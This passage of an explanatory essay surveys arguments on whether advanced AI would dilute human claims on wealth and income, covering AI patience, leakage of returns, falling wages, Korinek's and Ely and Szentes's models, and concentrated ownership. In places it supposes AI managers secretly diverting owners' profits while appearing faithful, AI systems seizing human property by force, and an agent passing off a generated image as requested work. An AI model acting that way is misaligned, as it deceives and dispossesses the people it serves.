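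But the argument also applies if the patient values are human. A human family or charity could use the same technology to hire a manager that never drifts from its instructions. Whether patience dilutes human claims therefore depends on whether the patient owners are humans or AI systems, and there is little evidence that they would be AI systems. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) names "greater patience" as one way AI agents could accumulate resources within a market economy, but only as a possibility.

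*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The models' discount rates were one-third to one-eighth of people's. At the typical human rate in this test, $100 due in 30 days is worth about $72 today, while at the models' rates it is worth at least $87. No one who really discounted the future that steeply would save for retirement, so these results are a poor guide to how much anyone would spend out of their wealth each year.

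The models' patience was also erratic. When the small model at the center of the study had to choose an investment for a deadline one to five years away, about half the time it picked one that paid out only after ten years. Several frontier models almost never made this mistake. Most models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) failed a more basic check, because their willingness to wait didn't vary consistently with the reward for waiting and the length of the delay. All of these models were choosing between imaginary sums, and none had assets or anything to spend them on.

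However, the AI share of wealth can eventually grow even if AI owners spend faster than people on average. Suppose AI systems own 1% of wealth, and people spend 3% of their own wealth each year. Systems holding nine tenths of the AI wealth spend 5% a year, and the rest spend nothing. The AI share falls at first because most AI wealth is spent faster than human wealth. But the frugal tenth keeps compounding, and AI wealth equals human wealth after about 230 years, compared with 153 if every AI system spent nothing.

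The same logic applies to human owners. If the owners of a tenth of human wealth also spend nothing and earn the same return, AI systems starting from 1% never reach parity. The spenders' shares shrink toward zero on both sides, and the patient humans and patient AI systems divide the economy in their original proportions, about 99% to 1%. Even if every AI owner spent nothing, the patient humans would end up with about 91%. A few patient human owners are enough to stop patient AI systems from taking over, provided that they and their heirs stay patient. Trammell already expects a growing share of income to go to family trusts and to foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that hardly matters if returns are many times higher.

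The human share would survive, but most people would benefit little because a few trusts would hold it. A household that had spent its capital would have no claim on those trusts.

### Leakage

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in January 2025 that human owners would not receive the whole return on their capital, because they cannot tell in advance how much each AI-run venture will make from the resources it rents. If a human-owned data center rents out chip time at $6 an hour to independent AI systems that can earn $7, $9 and $12 with it, the systems keep $1, $3 and $6. The owner could take it all only by knowing what each system could earn. Millidge concluded that losing even 1% to new entrants in each round would eventually dilute the original owners' share to almost nothing. A reader of Trammell's essay used this argument to predict that the human share of capital will go to roughly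 zero.

Suppose a fraction L of the return on human-owned capital ends up as AI-owned assets, and that humans and AIs both reinvest everything and earn the same rate of return. Human wealth then grows at (1 − L) times the rate of the whole economy. If humans own everything at the start and the economy grows G-fold, their share of wealth falls to G to the power −L.

| Leak (L) | Human share after 1,000-fold growth | Human wealth compared with the start |
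|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933 times |
| 10% | 50% | 501 times |
| 25% | 18% | 178 times |
| 50% | 3% | 32 times |

With a 1% leak, people still own 93% of the economy after it has grown a thousandfold. Their share halves only after the economy has doubled 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10^30. With a 10% leak it halves after ten doublings, and with a 50% leak after two. Millidge is right that any constant leak eventually takes the human share toward zero, but at 1% this requires so much growth that it matters little in practice.

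The argument therefore rests on another of Millidge's estimates, that incumbents probably capture less than half of new value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today. Leaks that large do make dilution fast. But the estimate is a rough historical judgment, and it covers what old owners lost to newcomers of every kind, nearly all of whom were people. If today's owners captured half of the new value, new human founders and investors took another 40%, and AI systems kept 10%, the leak out of human hands would be 10%. People would then hold half of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, instead of 3%.

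Leakage also speeds up with growth, because it is a fraction of the return. Thousandfold growth takes about 230 years at 3% a year and about 23 years at 30%. A leak that is harmless over a human lifetime in today's economy could matter within a few decades if growth were much faster.

Wossnig simulates a country that pays license fees to a foreign AI owner, who uses the surplus to buy shares in local capital. With fees at about an eighth of the country's output, about 70% of its capital stock ends up foreign-owned. If the fees rise to a quarter of output or more as automation spreads, nearly all of it does. Wossnig presents these results as conditional on the model's assumptions. The foreign owner is human, so the simulation shows how rent becomes ownership but does not address whether AI systems would ever collect rent.

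Christiano had answered a version of the leakage argument eleven years before. He argued that if capital owners keep losing value to whoever happens to be in the right place, then looking for such windfalls is profitable, and in a world of machine intelligence owners can invest in doing so. Someone with 20% of the world's wealth can own 20% of the machines that look for windfalls, and on average gets back what they lose.

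This works only if the AI systems that find windfalls pass them on to people. Systems that serve their owners will do so, but Millidge has in mind systems that work for themselves. In practice there would probably be some of each. Suppose the owners of human-owned capital lose half their return, but nine tenths of that loss goes to AI systems that pass it on to the people who own them. Then only 5% of the return ends up in AI ownership, and people keep 71% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold.

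The table also leaves out any flow of money from AI-owned assets back to people. Governments might tax those assets, and the AIs that own them might pay people for things the AIs need. If a tenth of the return on AI-owned assets flowed back into human wealth, the human share would no longer fall to zero. It would settle at about 17% with a 50% leak and at half with a 10% leak.

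## Would people become poorer, or only own a smaller share?

Whether a smaller share leaves people poorer depends on how fast output grows and on the prices of the things they buy. Some of those prices might rise because AI owners would compete with people for land and energy.

### Richer with a smaller share

AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that people would gain in absolute terms from sharing an economy with AI systems that have legal rights. AI systems that respect property law can get what they want only by offering something in return. They would also bring inventions, economies of scale and new trading partners. Barnett cites the standard view in economics that population growth tends to benefit the people already there, especially those who own capital. On this argument, people would own more wealth than before, though their share of the total might become very small.

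Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy, which dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position within a century or two. Most of the new wealth did not come at the aristocrats' expense, and many invested in industry and prospered. But aristocrats owned land, which became more valuable as the economy grew. Most people today own little besides their ability to work, so a farmhand replaced by a machine may be a closer comparison.

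Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, use a more recent example. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, the essay argues, all of humanity could live like Qatar's citizens. It calls a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. (The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.)

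Qatar's citizens are rich largely because their state owns enormous gas reserves, and the migrants have no stake in them. The comparison fits a future in which people keep the scarce resources and AI workers own nothing. The tax calculation also assumes that revenue keeps pace with output. Governments now raise much of their revenue from wages, so if that income went elsewhere, they would have to tax whoever received it, including any AI owners.

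Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing when automation arrives might starve. They consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has risen from under 10% of GDP a century ago to between 15% and 35%, but most of the world's people live in other countries.

A critic of Barnett's proposal objected that AI systems would multiply until resources ran short. Barnett replied that the same is true of people, since growth of 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the human population by more than 10^43. Scarcity would also discourage the creation of new AI systems by making them more expensive. That may well limit their numbers, but higher prices would still hurt people who have to buy the scarce resources, while helping those who own them.

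### Work for people when AI does everything better

People without property would depend on wages or transfers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people might still find paid work after AI systems become better at every job. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost billing, so she hires the slower accountant. The accountant gives up less to prepare the return, which economists call a comparative advantage.

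An AI system can copy itself, so unlike the lawyer, it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity than of time. The case for hiring people depends on which of the two is scarce. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, every chip-hour spent steering a repair robot is one not spent on the search. A person can repair the servers without using any chips, so the system gains by hiring one in exchange for something that takes it little chip time to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. This remains true however capable the system becomes.

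The argument fails if energy is scarce, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. People also need energy, and by assumption the AI system can do the repairs with less of it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Someone who works eight hours a day must therefore earn 0.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work, even before counting the energy it takes to grow food and heat a home. An AI system that could do an hour's work with 0.2 kilowatt-hours would pay a person no more than that for it, so the worker would earn at most 1.6 kilowatt-hours a day, less than the 2.4 their body needs.

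Chips are probably the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models, compared with about 3.5 billion workers in the world. But factories can make more chips, and will as long as a chip earns more than it costs. In the long run, the limit is more likely to be the energy, land and minerals that chips require, and people need energy and land too.

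Even while chips are scarce, a person can charge no more than the cost of the chip time their work saves. That cost is falling quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, AI work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year. The estimate comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so prices for practical work may fall more slowly.

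Some human work might survive for other reasons. AI systems trained on human writing could come to prefer that people do certain tasks, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. If AI labor were expensive, people would keep hiring one another. AI systems might also trade with people for the resources people own, even if human work were worthless to them. That trade would end once AI systems had acquired the resources, and people would then have neither the resources nor a wage.

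### Wages below subsistence

Comparative advantage means people can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that they will earn enough to eat. Barnett made this point in a January 2025 Epoch AI analysis of what would happen to pay if AI could do every job.

In the analysis, an economy produces output from labor, capital and land. AI workers count as labor, and nobody can make more land. If labor and capital both grow n-fold while technology stays the same, wages change by a factor of

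n^(−c)

where c is the share of income that goes to landowners. Suppose that share is 20%, and labor and capital both grow a hundredfold. Wages then fall by about 60%, because each worker has much less land to work with. Total output rises about 40-fold, and since landowners still receive a fifth of it, their income also rises about 40-fold. The same change that ruins somebody who lives on wages makes a landowner very rich.

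Better technology could prevent the fall in wages, but in this example it would have to make the economy about 2.5 times as productive. Barnett expects technology to hold wages up for many years but not forever, because productivity can't keep growing indefinitely. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

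Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved, labor became scarce and pay recovered. AI workers would remove this limit, because they could keep working for pay that no human could live on. Wages could then fall as low as the cost of running an AI system.

Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits does little to support these dates. Growth of 1% a year for a century raises productivity only 2.7-fold, so technology would reach its limits that soon only if AI sped up progress enormously. Wages could collapse earlier if AI workers multiply faster than the factories, railroads and other equipment they need. Laws that protect human jobs, distrust of AI managers and customers' preference for human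 workers could all delay the collapse.

Barnett is predicting low wages, not poverty, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

### How much paid work can AI do now?

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and an agent's score is the percentage of projects on which it does at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 the top score had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

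The July tests capped spending at $150 a project for the best model and $50 for most others, so when an agent's work is good enough, a freelancer is competing with something quite cheap. But the client still has to check the work. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which overstated the success rates of two new models by a factor of two to three. One of the AI models had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had asked for was obviously crude to anyone who opened the file.

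A high score on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs. The index also leaves out physical work.

AI could raise output while lowering some people's pay well before full automation. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which is a scenario and not a forecast, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in other occupations grows faster than it otherwise would.

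### Humans and machines as rivals for resources

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, turns the proposal to treat humans and machines alike into a formal model. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^a × (AhLh + AmLm)^(1−a)

T is a fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot grow, such as land or energy. Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am are the amounts of work each human and each machine does. The exponent a is the share of output that the owners of T receive as rent. A population grows when its members consume more than they need for subsistence and shrinks when they consume less. For a machine, subsistence is its running cost.

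Korinek's frontier shows every combination of human and machine populations that the economy can sustain if it wastes nothing. It runs from the largest possible human population to a population made up only of machines.

Machines increase the number of people the land can support if each machine adds more to output than it costs to run. With a = 0.3, a machine must do more than about 1.43 times as much work per unit of running cost as a person does per unit of subsistence. Otherwise, the human population is largest without machines.

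Suppose machines are so productive that human labor is negligible, and a is still 0.3. At the human end, 70% of output covers the machines' running costs, and people receive the other 30% as rent on the fixed factor, T. Korinek says this could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are free but own nothing, which Korinek calls "emancipated but broke". Output is divided the same way in both cases, so legal freedom for AI systems would not dilute human claims as long as people kept T and machine pay stayed at running cost.

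People would also do well in absolute terms. In this example, each time the work a machine does per unit of running cost doubles, output rises about fivefold, and the rent rises with it.

At the machine end, machines also own T and spend the rent on running more machines. Output is then about 2.3 times as large as at the human end, but people get none of it. Korinek argues that an economy doesn't need human customers, since machines can produce goods solely for other machines. Economic growth therefore doesn't prove that people are benefiting.

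### What would drive human ownership down?

The most pessimistic result in Korinek's slides is that, if machines keep getting more productive, the human wage and the human population both fall toward zero in the long run. This does not happen in three cases: AI systems have no property rights, they have no use for the fixed factors that human goods require, or they need something that only human labor can produce.

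The slides give no proof, and the result cannot hold in the simple version of the model if people keep a constant share of T. Suppose they keep a tenth of it. With a = 0.3, their rent is 3% of output. After three doublings of machine productivity, output is 128 times its original level, so their rent alone is nearly four times the original total output. People could also stop trading with machines and farm their own land. Without machines, a tenth of the land would support a tenth as many people as all of it would.

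In this version, the human population can therefore go to zero only if the human share of T does too. Korinek suggests in the January slides that sufficiently intelligent machines might be able to demand more than their running cost. In slides from September 2018, Korinek adds that AI systems might start with assets, accumulate them through higher productivity or greater patience, or take them through superior intelligence or brute force.

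Falling wages could also force people to sell assets. For example, a household that needs $30,000 a year and owns land worth $200,000, which brings in $10,000 a year, can save if it earns $25,000 in wages. If wages fall to $5,000, it is $15,000 short in the first year and has to start selling land. If rents and land prices don't change, it will have sold all its land in under eleven years. If rents triple before then, the household could live on the rent indefinitely if it still had all its land, but not if it had sold most of it. Buyers who foresaw the increase would pay more for the land, so the household would not have to sell as much. Rising rents would not help someone who owned no land.

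Korinek's assumption about population fits machines better than people. If people multiply whenever they have more than they need to survive, each person stays at subsistence even if humans own everything, because the extra income goes to feeding more people. But in modern societies, birth rates have mostly fallen as incomes have risen. With a stable population, people who kept their share of T would keep getting richer. The September slides use a more general growth rule, which also covers economies whose population does not follow income. They omit the claim that human numbers will fall to zero and instead attribute the danger to the scarcity of factors that nobody can reproduce.

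Some of the exceptions are more reassuring than others. AI systems might need human labor for something essential, but nobody has identified a product for which this would stay true. People could be useful without being essential, as they are to the prime-number system when chips are scarce, and still earn very little. AI systems might have no use for farmland if their energy and materials came from elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues mention an AI economy that operates entirely in space, which some people apparently consider likely. But on Earth, a field that can grow wheat can usually also hold solar panels or a data center.

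### The price of food and housing

People can therefore become poorer without selling anything, if AI owners bid up the prices of goods people need. Korinek expects the goods machines use to fall in price faster than the goods people consume, because the latter take more human labor to produce. If AI systems also compete for land and energy, food and housing might become more expensive even as most other goods get cheaper.

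Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $30,000 of it on food, rent and heating, leaving $20,000 for everything else. Its income then doubles to $100,000, while the cost of those necessities triples to $90,000. It has only $10,000 left, but if other goods are now ten times cheaper, that buys five times as many of them as before, and the household is better off. If the cost of necessities instead quadruples to $120,000, the household can no longer afford them all, however cheap other goods become. It is then poorer in the sense that matters most, even though its income has doubled.

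Owning land protects people against rising land prices. A family that owns its home and enough farmland to feed itself loses nothing when prices rise, and it could sell or lease some of the land at the higher price. A family that rents its home and owns only shares in a chip company is more exposed, because competing factories can eventually produce more chips and drive down chip prices.

### Two economies on one planet

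Growiec and colleagues consider a scenario in which people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side and AI systems respect human property. The human economy runs on human thinking, perhaps with AI tools, and grows slowly. The AI economy grows much faster, becomes increasingly self-contained and captures all the additional growth.

In this scenario, the human share of wealth shrinks toward zero, but the amount people own need not fall. Suppose people start with 99 units of wealth that grow by 2% a year, and AI systems start with one unit that grows by 20% a year. After 30 years, people have about 179 units and AI systems have about 237. The human share has fallen from 99% to 43%, but people are 81% richer than when they started.

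It is not obvious why people would miss out, though. In the three economists' formula for income, human-owned and AI-owned capital earn the same return. A person who owns computers could rent them to the AI economy for the same price as an AI owner. The human economy would stagnate only if people insisted on running their capital themselves, if AI owners refused to deal with them, or if much of the return never reached them. The human share could still fall if AI owners saved more than people did, but people would then share in the faster growth.

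Growiec and colleagues think the arrangement might not last, because two economies on a finite planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. AI systems that were capable enough might then stop respecting human property and take all the physical capital. The AI systems would then decide how much income people received, possibly none.

### Owning everything and receiving nothing

People could also lose their income while still owning every asset. Ely and Szentes (2024) show how this could happen in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, using a model of machines that copy themselves. In the model, people own all the firms and the entire fixed supply of electricity. They also decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can switch any machine off. Each machine's software decides only how to divide the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines,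 which carry copies of the same software.

The best machine for people makes exactly one replacement for itself and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. Suppose a small error produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself. If it gets the same electricity as the others, its descendants increase by 1% each generation, reaching about 21,000 times their original number after 1,000 generations. Machines with a stronger tendency to copy themselves can then spread in the same way.

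If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, the market can stop this. A machine that makes too many copies sells for nothing, so its owner has no reason to power it beyond the first copy, and it does not spread. But if buyers see only a noisy measure of each machine's output, Ely and Szentes prove that some errors are small enough to spread anyway, however precise the measure is. As an error gets smaller, the market's ability to penalize it shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in copying itself. The only stable outcome is therefore one in which people consume nothing.

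If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, electricity and machines both end up with a price of zero, and the economy produces nothing people can use. This is not dilution, because no AI system has acquired a claim on anything and people still own 100% of the economy.

The result depends on restrictive assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that it might be weaker if rising costs made it harder for machines to keep multiplying, or if people could offer machines a wider range of contracts. The model also assumes that people cannot modify the software. In reality, a manufacturer can check that a copy is identical to the original, which would catch copying errors but not flaws in a new system trained by an older one. People would probably also notice consumer goods becoming scarce long before they ran out, and could ban the machines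 responsible or return to an earlier design.

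## Does human ownership of AI firms keep the income in human hands?

People own nearly all the world's capital, including shares in AI firms, either directly or through pension funds and governments that hold assets on their behalf. If AI takes over work that people used to do, the wages they lose become profit for these owners. On this view, automation moves income from some people to others and need not dilute human claims on output.

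Suppose an insurance company pays its claims staff $50 million a year, then replaces them with AI systems that cost $10 million a year. The staff lose $50 million, the insurer's shareholders gain $40 million, and the other $10 million goes to the AI company, which passes part of it on to chipmakers and electricity suppliers. Competition may later force the insurer to cut its premiums, which would give customers some of the gain. All of these recipients are people or firms that people own, so the human share of income is still 100% even though the labor share has fallen.

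The argument holds however capable AI becomes, since a more capable system earns more for its owner. It would fail if profits stopped reaching the people who own the firms, or if AI systems came to own firms themselves.

### People as investors in a machine economy

In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, ems earn little more than their running cost, while biological humans are "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments" (quoted in Econlib, 2016). Hanson told MIT IDE that all humans would quickly have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and get richer fast.

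Much of that wealth would come from growth. Hanson thinks an em economy might double every month or faster, and doubling monthly would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Even if the human share fell from 100% to 1% over that year, humans would be about 40 times richer by the end. In a 2016 debate with Hanson on Econlib, economist Bryan Caplan called the growth forecast crazy and gave it less than a one in a million chance even if ems existed.

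Caplan accepts the point about ownership, though, and thinks Hanson undersells it. Nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan argues that people would live much better than robots that do the same work. Both would earn low wages, but people would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages.

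Hanson is more cautious about how long this would last, and wrote in the debate that people could own most of the em economy "for a while". The em era might last only a year or two, and Hanson doesn't claim to know what would follow it.

AI systems that served their owners faithfully would make the investors' position much safer than ems would. In the earlier example of a data center renting out chip time, independent AI systems keep $10 between them, which becomes AI-owned assets. If the systems belong to human-owned firms, the same $10 is profit for those firms' shareholders, so it stays in human hands even though the data center's owners don't receive it.

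AI systems that reliably serve their owners would protect even individual owners, since, as Christiano argued, each owner's machines would on average win back what that owner lost to others. This holds only if developers could build such systems and make them as productive as independent ones, which would otherwise take their business.

### New kinds of capital

The leakage argument comes from Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024, reposted January 2025), which also gives several other reasons to doubt that owning capital today secures ownership of capital later. One is that technological revolutions change what counts as capital. Capital was once mainly farmland. The Industrial Revolution added factories and railways, which earned higher returns and which their owners could keep expanding, and industrialists who started with little soon overtook the landlords.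 AI might similarly shift capital toward computing power, AI systems themselves, or assets nobody can yet describe. People who are good at judging older kinds of capital may be slow to buy these assets.

Many American families hold assets that are poorly suited to earning income from AI. According to Trammell, real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to producing computers, robots or energy. The land under it is usually worth little apart from its location. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's value therefore comes from an aging building and a location near other people, both of which Trammell expects to matter less in an automated economy.

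An owner who sees the change coming can sell old assets and buy new ones. Somebody also has to pay for the new capital, and almost all the money available belongs to people. Investors who fund a data center by buying shares in it own it, however novel its technology. Owners of older assets can profit too. Trammell notes that most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who could now ship goods more cheaply, and comparatively little went to the railroads' engineers and owners.

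How much of an AI firm's income goes to humans depends heavily on whether investors buy shares or lend. Suppose a new firm borrows $1 million at 10% interest and earns 50% a year on everything it has. After ten years it has about $58 million. It owes its lenders $2.6 million, and the founder keeps the other $55 million. If the investors had bought all the shares instead, they would own all $58 million. Millidge writes that many industrialists grew by borrowing, starting with a small loan for one factory or mine and reinvesting the profits. If the founder is a person, or an AI system that a person owns, the $55 million stays in human hands. If the founder is an AI system that owns itself, it holds about 95% of the firm's value, even though people supplied all the initial money.

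People also cannot buy AI hardware once and live off it indefinitely. Trammell cites an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. At that rate, $100 worth of chips is worth about $17 after five years. An owner who spent all the rental income instead of using some to replace the chips would soon have little stake left in AI.

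*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from obsolescence. Investors buy machines only if they expect to earn enough to cover the machines' loss in value, and faster progress makes that loss larger. Capital per worker may therefore stop growing while human work is still worth something. The capital share of income might then rise to 60% or 70% and stay there, so people would have wages as well as dividends.

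Albrecht argues that the capital share can approach 100% only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if returns stay high enough for capital to keep growing forever. Albrecht concedes that robots that build robots would make this more likely by making replacements cheaper. The two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which would be larger.

### Firms that outsiders cannot buy

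An investor who can't tell which firms will succeed can buy an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. If an index fund could cover the whole economy, people wouldn't need to understand AI to profit from it, because they would own a fixed share of whatever the economy produced.

Millidge replies that nobody can buy the whole economy. Index funds mostly hold established companies, whereas most of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Even in Silicon Valley, no fund owns a piece of every start-up. A saver might invest in a few of them through a pension fund that puts money into a venture capital fund, but middlemen charge fees at every step. The fastest-growing start-ups may not want outside money, because they can pay for their expansion from profits.

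Trammell writes that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones, and that most of these firms are private while they do it. Ordinary savers get some of this growth because public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and because banks lend out their customers' deposits. But Trammell thinks extreme inequality could shrink the stock market further. Firms list their shares to reach more investors, and they would have little reason to do so if hardly anyone outside a small rich group had money to invest.

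If listed firms grow by 4% a year and the economy grows by 6%, an index investor's share of the economy halves in about 36 years, even though the investor becomes about four times richer. The lost share goes to founders, early employees and private investors. As long as all of these are people, private firms concentrate wealth without reducing the human share.

This is also how new fortunes displace old ones at present. A founder with a good idea and no money can end up richer than any heir. Trammell expects this to stop once the entrepreneurs are AI systems with human owners, because the profits would go to people who already had capital. Human ownership of AI entrepreneurs would thus be the best way to keep income in human hands, but it would also keep that income with the same people. Independent AI entrepreneurs would displace old fortunes, much as human founders do now, but the human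 share of income would fall.

### Managers who keep the gains

Shareholders receive only what managers pay out. In the January 2018 slides, Korinek called high-tech corporations harbingers of artificially intelligent agents. These corporations absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves and accumulate growing wealth, while their shareholders have "very limited control rights". Korinek took the rising savings of IT companies as a hint that such agents were already capturing some of the economy's income.

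High corporate savings are weak evidence that shareholders are losing income. If a company keeps $10 billion of profit and invests it well, its shares become more valuable, and a shareholder who wants cash can sell a few. The company can also pay the money out later. Apple, for example, has spent hundreds of billions of dollars buying back its own shares.

Selling shares can help one shareholder, but it doesn't help shareholders as a group. Buyers pay for a share because they expect someone will eventually be able to take money out of the company. If they learned that the company's AI manager would divert a fifth of all future profits to its own projects, they would pay about a fifth less. The current owners would bear that loss, and people could not recover it by trading the shares among themselves. Whatever the manager could keep and spend would be an AI-owned asset, even if every registered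 shareholder were human.

Millidge expects AI managers to have a bigger advantage over investors than human managers do. An investor with a stake in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's managers think about it all day. In practice, investors can prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would probably also be smarter, faster and better informed than the people overseeing them, and better at coordinating with one another.

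Human managers want high salaries, job security and prestige, and shareholders have never fully stopped them from pursuing these at the owners' expense. An AI manager that served only its owners' interests could leave them with more of the profit than they get now. Shareholders could also use AI systems to audit the manager, although an auditor that was a copy of the manager would probably share its faults. But if owners cannot tell a faithful manager from one that only appears faithful, their shares protect them much less in practice than in company law.

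### What happened to the landed aristocracy?

Millidge cites the decline of the landed aristocracy as historical evidence, and Barnett draws the same comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Since the new industries needed huge investments, landowners seemed best placed to end up owning the factories.

Land itself certainly lost its place. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty estimates that farmland made up close to two-thirds of national wealth in Britain and France in the early eighteenth century, and that it makes up less than 2% today. The landowners held out longer than one might expect. Historian W. D. Rubinstein studied Britain's richest people through probate records, which value the estates of the dead, and concluded that more than half of them were landowners until about 1880. By then the Industrial Revolution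 was roughly a century old. (Probate valuations left out land until 1898, so Rubinstein had to estimate it from other sources.)

Few descendants of Europe's eighteenth-century nobles can live on rents today, and in many countries revolution or land reform took the nobles' estates. Critics of the comparison object that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. Many British titled families are still rich, especially those that own land in London, but they are a small and lucky group. England and Scotland together had 322 peers in 1707, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles.

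Piketty's *A Brief History of Equality*, which he discussed on Conversations with Tyler, attributes the rise of equality to movements against aristocratic and colonial societies, not to deterministic economic forces. According to Pacific Standard's *The Dead Are Wealthier Than the Living*, the Great Depression and the world wars destroyed the gentry who lived off inherited wealth. If politics and war caused most of the aristocrats' losses, their decline is better evidence that property can be insecure than that old owners cannot buy into new industries.

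The industrialists who overtook the landlords were also free people who kept their own profits. Landlords did much better when their tenants had nowhere else to go. Millidge notes that under feudalism landlords captured almost the whole surplus, because harvests were fairly predictable and everyone needed land. AI systems that people own are more like the factories than the factory owners, so we can learn little about them from the comparison with landlords and industrialists. The comparison fits independent AI systems better, and in their case it suggests that old owners can lose their dominance peacefully, over a century or more at nineteenth-century rates of growth, and presumably sooner if AI makes the economy grow faster.

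### Which people would receive the income?

Human ownership of AI firms does not by itself benefit people who own no shares. This is the main concern of Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when rich people accumulated capital, wages rose and returns fell, which limited inequality. Once machines can replace workers, that limit disappears. They conclude that without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when the transition occurs, or to their heirs.

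Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that this follows almost trivially from the essay's assumptions, several of which go unstated. For the conclusion to hold, people must remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly even though AI systems outthink them, and live under a legal system that respects private property on any scale. Mowshowitz finds that combination implausible. So does technology analyst Ben Thompson, who discusses the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Thompson finds it odd that AI would become so capable and still obey human owners and the property law of 2025.

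Mowshowitz is also less troubled by inequality in itself, and would happily be a thousand times richer in a world where others owned galaxies. But people who owned nothing and whose work was worthless would die without redistribution or charity, however rich the world became.

If everybody held the same mix of assets, full automation would make income about as unequal as wealth is now. The American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to around 0.75, well above the highest national figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Stock would probably gain the most from automation, and its ownership is even more concentrated than that of wealth overall. The ownership figures below are for 2023 and come from Trammell. The last column divides each group's share of the stock by its share of the population.

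| Americans by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock | Average holding (national average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Poorer half | 1% | 0.02 |

Barnett and colleagues, who expect nearly everyone to benefit from automation, argue that even small amounts of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. As a rough test using the table, suppose wages vanish and all income goes to shareholders in proportion to their holdings. A household with a typical holding for the poorer half would get 2% of the average income. If it earns half the average today, the economy would have to grow 25-fold for the household to regain its current income. That would take about 12 years at 30% annual growth and more than a century at 3%.

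The test is harsh because it counts only shares, and people own other things too. If income followed total wealth, of which the poorer half holds less than 3%, the household would need a little over eightfold growth. So Barnett and colleagues could be right about small owners if growth is very fast, but those owners would still have to get through the years before growth made up for their lost income. Growth would not help people who own nothing. By Trammell's figures, 42% of Americans had no stock in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

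Whole countries that start with little capital could also stay relatively poor. Poor countries have tended to catch up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If work no longer matters, Trammell expects each country's relative income to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with. Natural resources would help poor countries only a little, because they bring in about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

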